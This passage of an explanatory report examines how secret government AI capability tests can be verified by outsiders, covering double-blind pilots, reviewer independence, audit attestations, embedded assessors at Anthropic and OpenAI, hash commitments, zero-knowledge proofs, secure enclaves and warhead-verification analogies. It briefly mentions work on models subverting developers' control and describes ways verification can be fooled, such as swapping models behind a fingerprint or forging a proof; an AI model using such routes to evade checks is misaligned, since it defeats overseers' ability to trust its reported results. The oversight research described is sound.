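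Google DeepMind took part in a more realistic pilot, announced in August by Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. This time the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, was proprietary and the test prompts were private. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, used reserved prompts that no model had ever processed, on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute, a government body, used its own prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

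*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how the arrangement was meant to keep the prompts from Google and the model's weights from the evaluators. It does not report how the model scored. It acknowledges that AVERI could not inspect all of Google's code, because rebuilding the model from open components would have taken too much work. It also acknowledges that Google's own services helped to verify the enclave. AVERI accepted the set-up knowing that some code was unexamined. The pilot shows that a company and an evaluator can agree to combine real secrets in this way, though the evaluator still had to trust Google to some extent.

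The same method could let an outsider run code on an agency's secret logs. That would work well for recounting successes, but less well for finding unexpected faults. The router error in Zero Energy, for instance, did not make the success count wrong. A reviewer who receives only approved totals can't look at how the models got in, so they would miss a fault like that.

American efforts are at an earlier stage. In March 2026, CAISI signed an agreement with OpenMined to research evaluations in which the model, data or benchmark must stay confidential, including for national security reasons. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) describes planned research but no completed evaluation. In July, NIST launched a test facility where developers can volunteer models for testing on data they have not seen (NIST, 2026). This keeps the test out of training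 data, but outsiders still cannot inspect it.

A facility of this kind could still let outsiders check the secret test indirectly. They could submit several models whose abilities were already well known and see whether the test ranked them correctly. If a model that can barely write a working program were rated a dangerous hacker, something would be wrong with the test. The NSA could allow this for its classified benchmark without showing anyone the tasks, although repeated submissions might help a developer work out where the threshold lies.

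### When the outsider disagrees

HEI could turn away people with conflicts of interest because 13 teams had applied. An agency with a classified finding would have far fewer candidates, because each would need to understand frontier models and cyber operations and hold a security clearance. Many people with that combination have probably worked for the agencies they would be checking. Classification would also have made it much harder to bring in a foreign team like Krewski's.

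The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Department of Defense designate federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as assessors, while government agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and technical staff, and they do not depend on AI developers for money because their contracts restrict outside work. Using them would solve much of the staffing problem. But the centres the proposal names work under contracts with the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA. They would be well placed to catch a developer's errors, but it is less clear that they would be free to report findings that embarrass the NSA.

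Even a reviewer with no such contract may want to be invited back. Suppose a reader is 69% confident in a danger after a positive test, as in the earlier worked example, and a reviewer with full access endorses 95% of correct findings and 30% of mistaken ones. An endorsement then has a likelihood ratio of about 3.2 and raises the reader's confidence to 88%. If the reviewer, afraid of losing access, also endorses half of the findings they privately think are wrong, they endorse 97.5% of correct findings and 65% of mistaken ones. The ratio falls to 1.5, and an endorsement raises the reader's confidence only to 77%.

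In this example, an objection is equally strong evidence whether or not the reviewer depends on the agency. It is 14 times more likely if the finding is mistaken than if it is correct, and it cuts the reader's belief in the finding to about 14%. Readers should therefore take a dependent reviewer's criticism seriously but give less weight to the praise. An agency that wants readers to trust its reviewers' endorsements could appoint reviewers for a fixed term, or let another body choose them, as HEI's panel did.

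Review before publication creates a similar problem. An agency has good reason to remove a working exploit from a reviewer's report, but the same power lets it remove the reviewer's finding that the test was badly designed. Readers who know this can conclude little from a report that contains no criticism. The agency and the reviewer could agree beforehand on what the agency may remove, how long it has to object, and who settles disputes. They could also agree on a few plain verdicts that the reviewer may always publish, such as "we reproduced the score", "we did not" and "we did not have enough access to tell".

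The hardest case is a reviewer who disagrees with the agency about classified evidence. The reviewer may be allowed to say that the agency is wrong but not why, so the public has two statements it can't check instead of one. Sometimes the disagreement itself may be secret. The American biosecurity board's 12 to 6 vote on Fouchier's bird flu paper suggests a partial solution, because a vote count reveals no laboratory method. A review panel could publish its vote and say whether the dissenters objected to the scoring, the elicitation or the conclusion. Outsiders still couldn't tell who was right, but they would know that some people who had seen the evidence were unconvinced, and which part of the finding to ask about.

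## Auditors who vouch for the work

An independent auditor who has seen secret material can sign an attestation, a statement of what they checked and what they concluded, for people who will never see the material. Readers have to trust the auditor as well as the agency, but they can often learn more about an auditor's methods and interests than about a classified test.

The wording used to describe an audit matters a great deal, because "independent experts reviewed the evaluation" could mean that they spent three months with the logs or that they read a two-page summary. Accountants have the same problem and deal with it by giving certain phrases fixed meanings.

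### Two levels of assurance

ISAE 3000 is an international standard for checking information other than ordinary financial accounts, such as a company's carbon emissions figures. It has two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, auditors gather enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low. They then give a positive opinion, for example that the figure is correct "in all material respects". For limited assurance, they do less work and accept more risk, and they conclude only that nothing came to their attention to suggest that the figure was materially wrong.

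Suppose an agency scored 40 attempts on a secret cyber range and scored four of them incorrectly. An auditor who reads ten logs chosen at random will miss all four errors about 30% of the time. One who reads 20 will miss all four about 5% of the time. If they found no errors, either auditor could truthfully report that nothing had come to their attention, but the second would have much better grounds for a positive opinion. ISAE 3000 does not set percentages like these, so auditors have to judge how much work is enough.

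At both levels, the auditor needs criteria for judging the claim, and the standard requires that the intended readers can see them. That requirement is hard to meet for the NSA's benchmark, whose threshold is classified. An auditor could report in full to officials and legislators with clearances, but could tell the public only that a model had met classified criteria.

### Following the procedure and being right

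Auditors can check that testers followed their procedure without checking that the conclusion is right. Recounting the runs on AISI's Zero Energy range would not have exposed the router error, though comparing the network with its design might have. An auditor would have to judge the conclusion itself to decide whether the range was a "hardened target" in OpenAI's sense, and that requires a specialist in network security.

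METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is an example of this deeper kind of check. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low. But it thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An auditor with a checklist could easily have missed this disagreement, and readers would not have learned of it from the word "verified" alone.

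### A model attestation

Suppose an agency announces that Model X took over a classified cyber range in 14 of 40 attempts. An auditor with good access might sign the following statement.

| Sentence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "We examined the agency's statement that Model X took over its range in 14 of 40 attempts." | Readers know which claim the auditor checked | Anything else officials say about Model X |
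| "We confirmed with the developer which version the agency tested, and that its cyber safeguards were off." | The score belongs to that version | What the public could get the commercial version to do |
| "We read the logs of all 40 attempts, and 14 met the scoring rule." | The count is right | Whether the rule is sensible |
| "We searched the agency's computing records and found no other attempts." | The agency probably didn't leave out failures | Runs on machines the auditor didn't know about |
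| "In our opinion, the statement is correct in all material respects." | Reasonable assurance about the number | Whether the number means that the model is dangerous |
| "We inspected five of the range's 20 machines, and nothing came to our attention to suggest that its defences were weaker than described." | Limited assurance about the defences | The other 15 machines |
| "We have no opinion on whether Model X could attack a real network." | Nothing, but it prevents a misreading | The question most readers care about |
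| "The agency chose and paid us. It removed two passages from our full report, and neither affected our opinion." | Readers can allow for the auditor's interests | What the passages said |

With this statement, readers can be fairly sure that the test produced the announced score, though the score may still be a poor measure of the danger. A press office might shorten the statement to "independent auditors confirmed the threat", so the auditor should keep the right to correct misquotations in public.

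An auditor who sees too little to reach a conclusion can formally decline to give one, which is called a disclaimer. Readers learn more from a disclaimer than from silence, because it shows that somebody tried to check and couldn't.

### Who could audit a government tester?

Inspectors general are the obvious candidates in the United States. They oversee federal agencies from within, have the legal power to see records, and employ staff who can hold clearances. CAISI falls under the Commerce Department's inspector general, while the NSA has its own, whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms. An inspector general could compare a tester's draft with the published version and ask who changed it, which an outside laboratory could not do. Inspectors general are less used to judging whether a cyber range is realistic, and would probably have to borrow specialists for that.

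Inspectors general are also easier to remove in practice than in law. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed more than a dozen without giving Congress the required 30 days' notice. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) is more independent of the president because it works for Congress, and its head serves a 15-year term. But it can't sue for records about activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence, which could be an obstacle at the NSA. Congress also has to want the audits. In 2008 the GAO's head, David Walker, told a Senate hearing that his office still had space at the NSA but didn't use it, because nobody in Congress was asking for audits there.

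Outsiders with security clearances can contradict the NSA in public. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal body, examined the agency's secret bulk collection of Americans' phone records. In January 2014 it reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. The board had its own staff and a role set by law. When an agency convenes an advisory panel for a single evaluation, the agency can choose the members and the questions, so readers should give that panel's endorsement less weight.

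### The proposal to use federal research centres

Federally funded research centres are a fourth option. The Federation of American Scientists proposed them in October 2026 as an outside check on the director of the NSA, who both sets the classified standard and decides which models meet it. The candidates are Lincoln Laboratory, the Software Engineering Institute, the MITRE National Security Engineering Center, and the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing.

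The agencies would keep the final decision, as they do in FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services. In that programme, outside assessors test a service and officials then decide whether to authorise it. Separately, NIST would consult the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, then publish criteria for the "trusted partners" who get early access to covered models.

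The proposal says an extra assessor would add time and cost, but that the cost is manageable because the centres are already equipped for such work. Time may be the harder problem, because the government gets at most a 30-day head start with a covered model. METR's autumn study of Anthropic took eleven weeks with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Fitting that much work into 30 days would take six or seven people. METR was studying a broader question, so an audit of one cyber score might be quicker. A centre could also audit the benchmark itself before any model arrives, and use the 30 days only to check the model version, the logs and the score.

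The centres' existing relationships with the agencies, which the proposal counts as an advantage, would help an assessor get started but also weaken its independence. The NSA sponsors the Institute for Defense Analyses' centre, so that centre is a poor choice to check the NSA's benchmark. MITRE, Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute are somewhat less closely tied to the NSA, but they too depend on its parent department.

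An agency could also overrule its assessor without the public finding out. Congress could reduce this risk by requiring the agency to tell the relevant committees whenever it departs from an assessment and explain why. The notices could be classified, but the agency could probably publish how many it sends.

### What AI companies now allow

Some AI companies have recently given outside assessors better access than any government is known to have given to its own tests. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes six METR staff working in company offices with company equipment. Anthropic cannot veto their reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require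 narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

The first large report under these terms suggests how much even narrow redactions can remove. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR discloses in the opening note that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

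METR could freely publish its main conclusions, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also gave readers a benchmark estimate to examine, in which the recent rate of improvement was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), or 1.4 times when METR included other developers' models. But METR warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty, and another evaluator with the same access might have reached a different figure.

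The number of redactions is a poor measure of an auditor's freedom. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed another part of Anthropic's report for METR under older terms that let the company veto publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, but the reviewers had worked only from the company's own internal report, so they had seen far less that it might want to hide. The veto also makes the published reviews a less reliable sample, because readers can't know whether a company with that power has blocked others.

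OpenAI announced METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire as assessors in November. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, they publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. The details vary. The table draws on Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), which quotes the terms at length.

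| Assessor at OpenAI | Work | A notable limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months, looking for signs that models subvert their developers' control | It can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
| Transluce | Six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | It can't publish results about models that only OpenAI uses |
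| METR | A search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding success | The first phase covers only that run |
| Goodfire | Analysis of models' internals during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. She also said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, who often point out what an investigator has missed. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind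 of work, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance.

Apollo's rule about employees is the most worrying of these limits. Financial auditors also ask managers for written confirmation, but they don't let it replace other evidence. If an employee tells Apollo that a safety test was careless, OpenAI can decline to confirm it, and Apollo must then prove it another way or leave it out. Apollo may at least report that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions.

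If a government copied Transluce's terms, its auditors could discuss only released models. Executive Order 14409 concerns models that developers have not yet released, so an auditor would have to stay silent during the weeks when officials were acting on the finding.

Other audit terms would suit a secret government test because they reveal nothing hazardous. Transluce will publish what access it requested and what OpenAI refused, and will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states in one sentence that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. An agency could let its auditors publish a similar sentence about a classified evaluation and give their complete findings to a congressional committee.

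### Audits that governments now require of companies

In December 2026 Reuters reported, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. This carries out part of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, voluntary commitments that the companies signed in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027. The auditors may therefore start work without agreed criteria, and the first attestations may be hard to compare.

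Illinois has gone further with SB 315, signed in July 2026. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028.

Both measures apply to companies, so neither gives anyone the right to audit the NSA, CAISSI or a classified finding. They could still help indirectly. If a government announces that a model is dangerous, the developer's auditor may be able to say whether the company's own tests of the same version support that conclusion, provided classification rules allow it.

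*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026), from the nonprofit AVERI, proposes a more detailed scale for company audits. Its four AI Assurance Levels run from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive its auditors. The levels in ISAE 3000 mainly reflect how much evidence the auditor gathers, whereas these also reflect how much the auditor has to trust the company. The model attestation above would probably rank low because its auditor read every log but relied on the agency to have recorded the attempts honestly. To reach the top level, an auditor would need something like their own recording of the test as it happened.

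### Who pays, who chooses and who can end the contract

Payment is the easiest of these to check. METR is funded mainly by donations. It accepts no money from AI companies and refuses donations from frontier companies' employees, though it uses large amounts of free computing from the companies it studies. AISI is among its funders, so METR is financially freer to criticise Anthropic than the British government's testers, and readers would want a different auditor for AISI. Transluce also takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, but OpenAI covers the computing costs.

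Money is only part of independence. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, partly because METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also objects to Anthropic's comparison with supervisors who work inside banks, because Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes, while a bank can't dismiss its regulator.

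METR's November reports partly answer the first objection. METR said publicly that Anthropic might have crossed a warning threshold and that the company had redacted most of the best evidence. A captive auditor would not be eager to publish either statement. The second objection remains unanswered, but a rule for public companies in the United States would help. A company that dismisses its auditor must disclose this within four business days, along with any recent disagreements between them. An AI company could adopt the same rule voluntarily, and Congress could impose it on an agency that ends an outside reviewer's access.

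Each member of Transluce's team needs OpenAI's approval. It is reasonable for OpenAI to screen them for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, but a company or an agency could use the same power to keep out its sharpest critics. This would be harder if another body chose the auditors, as in the air pollution reanalysis, and the agency checked only their clearances.

CAISI would be a natural choice to audit the NSA's benchmark, because it has tested many frontier models and belongs to a different department. But its independence is now in doubt. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the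 National Cyber Director. A White House official cited coordination problems. According to the same report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the centre six months earlier.

In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre also had no permanent leader. One director had lasted only days in April and the next resigned after a few months, leaving the head of NIST as acting director. Critics feared that the White House might alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought that closer ties to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISSI, but said in a statement that Trump had established a Super Intelligence Force, had asked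 his science advisers for a report on risks, and would ensure continued American leadership.

The two accounts differ in detail but agree that the White House was taking closer control of the centre. Neither includes evidence that anyone changed a result. But the arrangement would make CAISSI a weak check on the NSA, because Kratsios and Cairncross hold two of the posts that the NSA's director must consult when deciding what counts as a covered frontier model. If CAISSI's auditors found such a decision wrong, they would have to tell people who had helped make it.

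## Proving a result with cryptography and secure hardware

Cryptography and secure hardware can do part of an auditor's job, so readers depend less on any one person's word. An agency can use a hash commitment to show that it did not change its test or pass mark after seeing the result. A developer can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a particular model got a particular score while keeping the model secret. A trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor, runs a test and signs a record of what it ran.

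| Tool | What goes in | What comes out | What a reader can be sure of | What the reader still has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash commitment | A file with the tests and pass mark, plus a random string | A short fingerprint, and later the file itself | The agency had this exact file when it published the fingerprint | That the agency had not already run the test, and has no other commitments it is hiding |
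| Zero-knowledge proof | The model's secret weights, its public design and the test questions | The answers or score, a fingerprint of the weights, and a proof | A model of this design, with weights matching this fingerprint, gives these answers | The proof software and the cryptography behind it |
| Trusted execution environment | An encrypted model from the developer and an encrypted test from the auditor | A score, and a signed record with fingerprints of the model and the test | The processor ran this test on this model and got this score | The maker of the hardware, and the test code |

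### Sealing the test in advance

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, called its fingerprint. For a good hash function, nobody has published a practical way to recover a file from its fingerprint or to find two files with the same fingerprint.

Suppose an agency will call a model dangerous if it completes a cyber range in at least 4 of 10 attempts. Before the test, the agency publishes the fingerprint of the character "4" under SHA-256, a widely used hash function. That fingerprint begins 4b227777. If the model then succeeds four times, officials can't raise the threshold to 5 unnoticed, because the fingerprint of "5" begins ef2d127d.

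This simple version doesn't hide the pass mark, because anyone can compute the fingerprints of the numbers from 0 to 10 and see which one matches. The agency therefore adds a long random string to the "4" before computing the fingerprint, and reveals both afterwards. It can seal the tasks, the scoring rules and the token budget in the same way, with almost no effort.

If the tasks are too dangerous to publish, the agency can open the file to an inspector general or a congressional committee, who can compute the fingerprint themselves and compare it with the public one. It could also fingerprint each task separately and let outsiders with clearances pick a few at random to inspect.

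An agency could still cheat by running the test first and then committing to a pass mark that suits the result. It could also publish eleven commitments, one for each possible mark, and open only the one that suits it. Readers therefore need a complete list of the agency's commitments, with dates that somebody else recorded.

Anthropic (2026) keeps a list of this kind for software flaws that its models have found. On 2 November it held 7,349 fingerprints of findings that the company had reported or planned to report. Anthropic reveals the details of a finding when its disclosure window closes. Withdrawn entries stay on the list, so outsiders can count the findings whose details were never revealed. The dates on the list are weaker evidence, because they come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the company computed or listed the fingerprint.

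Anthropic and OpenAI included no fingerprint in their December statement about secret cryptographic discoveries. Even if each had published a fingerprint of its write-up that day, readers could never have used them to check whether the two companies had worked separately.

### Proving a score without showing the model

A developer could lie about the score of a model that nobody else can run. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) gave the first end-to-end demonstration of a way to prevent this for many types of model. The developer converts the model's calculations into a long list of equations that hold only if every step is right, and publishes a fingerprint of the weights. It then runs the model on the test questions as usual and, for each answer, produces a proof that weights with that fingerprint give that answer to the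 question. Readers can check the proofs and count the correct answers, or the developer can add a further proof of the total and keep the answers private.

A proof takes much longer to produce than to check. For a toy language model with 250,000 parameters, producing one proof took 2,781 seconds (about 46 minutes) and required a 219-gigabyte file called a proving key, while checking the proof took under three seconds. Each token a language model writes needs a separate proof, so proving a 100-token answer would take about three days on one machine, although several machines could share the work.

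Other researchers have since produced proofs for much larger models. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) cites a system called zkLLM that produces a proof for a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes. This model has 52,000 times as many parameters as the earlier model, yet the proof takes about a third of the time and is only about 200 kilobytes. *NanoZK* (2026) proves a model's computation layer by layer.

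Such proofs are still far from covering the cyber tests that governments care about. Even if one 15-minute proof covered 1,000 tokens, one of AISI's 100-million-token attempts at The Last Ones would need 100,000 proofs, or nearly three years of computing, for a model that is small by current standards. The proof would also have to cover the simulated network. South and colleagues found it hard to design a private proof even for a coding test, because it must show that the model wrote each token in order and that the finished program ran correctly. Designing one for a range of 20 machines would be far harder, so this method looks more promising for question-and-answer tests, such as those on biology.

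When the questions are secret too, a proven score of 44% means very little by itself. South and colleagues call such results "information-free in a vacuum". A comparison is more useful. If CAISI could prove that GPT-5.5 scored 78% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 44% on the same sealed version of PortBench, readers would at least know that the gap was real. They could infer little about a model's size from a proof, however, because Gong and colleagues show that a valid proof doesn't establish how much computation the provider did.

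### Google's proof and its bugs

Google's disclosure of a quantum attack in March 2026 is the best-known use of a zero-knowledge proof for a hazardous finding. Babbush and Neven (2026) estimated in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, about a twentieth of the number in earlier estimates, could break a common form of elliptic curve cryptography in minutes. After talking to the American government, Google withheld the circuits, which are the sequences of quantum operations that reduce the computing resources the attack needs. It published a proof that a checking program had run a central part of each circuit on 9,024 random inputs, got the right answers and counted the operations.

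The errors that Keegan Ryan's team found were in this checking program. Their employer, the security company Trail of Bits, explains in *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) that they forged a proof for a circuit that supposedly used none of the most demanding operations, while Google's circuit needed at least 2.1 million. Google's own software accepted the forgery. The cryptography correctly showed that the program had run and reported zero, but the program's count was wrong. The errors did not affect Google's scientific claims.

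Trail of Bits concludes that such proofs "redistribute trust" from scientific experts to programming languages, compilers and cryptographers. It could find the errors only because Google had published the checking program with good instructions. An agency that offers such a proof should do the same, since otherwise readers can't tell what has been proved.

Google's circuits stayed secret for about two months. *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (Gidney, 2026) reports that a researcher in France published similarly efficient circuits on 1 June, after working out the key ideas from the Google team's earlier papers. Gidney, who found the original improvement, now thinks Google should simply have published its circuits. The announcement drew people to the problem, and knowing that a solution exists makes it easier to find. A proof also tells criminals whom to threaten for the details. These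 objections would apply fully to a proof that a model had broken a particular cipher, but less to an ordinary test score, because there is no method behind it for others to rediscover.

### Running the test in a sealed processor

Secure hardware is much cheaper than a zero-knowledge proof, but readers have to trust whoever made it. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a procedure for a developer and an auditor who don't trust each other:

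1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test code and data.
2. The processor starts its sealed area from public software and signs a statement of what it has loaded.
3. The developer and the auditor check the signature, then send in the model and the test, encrypted so that only the sealed area can read them.
4. The sealed area runs the test, releases one overall result and signs a record that ties the result to fingerprints of the model and the test. The record goes into a public log.

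Schnabl and colleagues tested this on Amazon's cloud with Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, using 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. Running the model in a secure enclave cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 on an ordinary graphics processor, and was much slower, at about 2 tokens a second instead of 202. This was mostly because the enclave had no graphics processor. The researchers expect that secure graphics processors could cut the overhead to about fivefold. Google DeepMind's double-blind pilot has since used secure enclaves with a commercial model, so this approach is closer to practical use on large models.

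In the prototype, everyone had to trust Amazon. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack this type of hardware. The parties could repeat the test on hardware from several makers, so that readers could choose which signature to trust, but the secrets would leak if any one machine's security failed. For a test run by the NSA, readers would also want a signing key that the NSA does not control.

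The prototype also shows how an accurate record can mislead. The sealed area had too little memory for the full model, so the researchers compressed it. The compressed version scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the full version on the graphics processor. Part of the gap comes from a difference in how much text each could handle at once. A signed record of the 51.4% would be accurate, but someone who took it as a score for the full model would underestimate that model. The procedure can at least sign a record that one version came from the other, so readers can see that the two differ.

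### A flawless proof of a useless score

Suppose an agency seals a test of 50 hacking tasks and commits to calling a model dangerous if it scores 30% or more. Model X solves six tasks, or 12%. The fingerprint matches, the proof is valid, and the agency announces that the model is below the danger threshold.

A reviewer with a security clearance later examines the tasks and finds that 40 of the 50 require a program that nobody installed on the test machines. Model X had solved six of the ten tasks that were possible. Every statement the agency proved was true, but the statements don't support its conclusion, because no model could have scored above 20% and reached the threshold.

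The proof would not rule out poor elicitation either. If the agency had stopped each attempt after a few thousand tokens, it could prove that it applied this limit, but not that the limit was high enough. South and colleagues acknowledge that a proof of this kind "is only as useful as the evaluation itself".

A proof about Model X also doesn't show that the developer is selling Model X. To check this, South and colleagues suggest letting users challenge the developer to prove that a particular answer came from weights with the same fingerprint. If the developer secretly used another model for a tenth of its answers, 20 random challenges would miss this about 12% of the time. Even if the developer passed every challenge, it could still have changed the filters around the weights, because the challenges cover only the weights.

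In the earlier worked example, a proof that removed all doubt about the agency's reporting would raise the reader's confidence from 49% to only 69%, because the test would still have the same error rates. If the agency ran five tests and proved only that at least one was positive, the reader's confidence would be 38%, even if the proof were flawless.

### Confirming a warhead without seeing its design

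Arms control has a similar problem. An inspector wants to know that an object is a real nuclear warhead before counting its destruction under a treaty, but the owner can't reveal the design. Electronic devices that measure the object and show only pass or fail have been hard to trust, because the owner might rig them and the inspector might use them to spy.

Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed an alternative in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). The owner shines neutrons through the object onto detectors, where they form bubbles. Suppose both sides agree that each detector should end with 1,000 bubbles. Behind a dense part of a real warhead, a detector would collect only 300, so the owner secretly gives it 700 beforehand. If the object is genuine, all the detectors end with about 1,000 and the inspector sees a blank image. If a fake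 lets through enough neutrons for 450 bubbles, that detector ends with 1,150.

An owner could try to cheat by preparing detectors to suit a fake. To prevent this, the owner prepares two sets of detectors, and the inspector decides at random which to use on the object under inspection and which on a reference warhead. Glaser (2015) puts the inspector's confidence at 50% after one round and 95% after five. The owner also has a reason to be honest, because the image stays blank only if the objects match, and a failed attempt to cheat could reveal something about the design.

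The 2014 results came from calculations. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, built a small version with seven detectors. Their "warhead" was a pattern of two-inch aluminium and steel cubes, which they tested from one angle at one neutron energy. The matching pattern gave a blank image, as expected. Three of the four fakes were obvious. The fourth, in which aluminium replaced a single steel cube, was less clear, because a genuine object would produce a mismatch that large about 1.3% of the time. Philippe and colleagues recommended a stricter criterion or repeated tests for changes that small. They used no nuclear material and said further work would need it.

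Even a perfect comparison would establish only that two objects are the same. If the owner supplied two identical fakes, they would match. The inspector therefore needs at least one warhead that both sides accept as real, and Philippe and colleagues suggest taking it from a deployed missile or other delivery system of the inspector's choice. A country is unlikely to arm its missiles with dummies in case an inspector picks one, but that is a judgement about the country, and neutron measurements can't establish it. Later work hasn't removed this requirement. Hecla and Danagoulian (2017), in *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena*, simulated a scheme based on different physics that also compares the warhead with a "previously authenticated template".

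Checking whether two AI models are the same is easy, because identical files have identical fingerprints, but there is no agreed reference for how dangerous a model is. An agency could begin to supply one by proving how its sealed test scored several downloadable models, whose abilities outsiders can measure. If the models that are better at hacking scored higher, readers would have some reason to believe a secret model's score on the same test. If a model that outsiders knew was good at hacking scored 12%, they would know the test was faulty without seeing its tasks.

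## Secret technical claims that were later checked

Goldman thought that an expert's track record might be the best evidence of their reliability, but governments' secret findings about AI are too recent to have much of a track record. Older secret claims on other subjects can partly substitute. In the six cases below, American officials, or scientists working for them, made a technical claim and withheld material that outsiders needed to check it. Later evidence supported some claims and discredited others, and one is still disputed.

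### The Data Encryption Standard

In 1973 the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST) asked for proposals for a cipher to protect the government's unclassified data. IBM's design became the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977. The NSA had advised on the design and certified that, as far as it knew, DES had no statistical or mathematical weaknesses.

The government published the algorithm but not the reasons for its design. Much of the secrecy concerned the S-boxes, eight tables that each turn six bits into four and keep the cipher from being trivial to break. IBM told critics that it couldn't explain all its design criteria because the NSA had asked it not to. Some critics suspected that the NSA had put a trap door in the S-boxes to read messages. Others complained that the 56-bit key was short enough for a rich attacker to try every possibility.

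Congress could question people who knew the secret. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978) gives the conclusions of a classified staff study, which drew on interviews with the NSA, IBM and others and on more than 200 pages of documents. The committee concluded that the NSA had not tampered with the design of DES, and reported that the agency had convinced IBM that a shorter key was sufficient. It said it could not settle the scientific dispute over how long an attack would take, though most of the scientists it consulted thought DES would be adequate for at least five to ten years. The public summary ran to four pages and didn't explain the S-boxes, so it gave sceptics little to evaluate. A declassified NSA history describes the result as a clean bill of health that "hardly quieted the academic uproar".

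The explanation came from outside researchers around 1990, when Biham and Shamir's *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* and related papers described a powerful new attack on ciphers. The attacker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and follows the difference through the cipher. Because the cipher combines both messages with the same key bits, the key cancels out when the attacker compares them. DES resisted the attack surprisingly well. An attacker would have to get the target machine to encrypt about 10^14 chosen messages, which is hardly ever practical.

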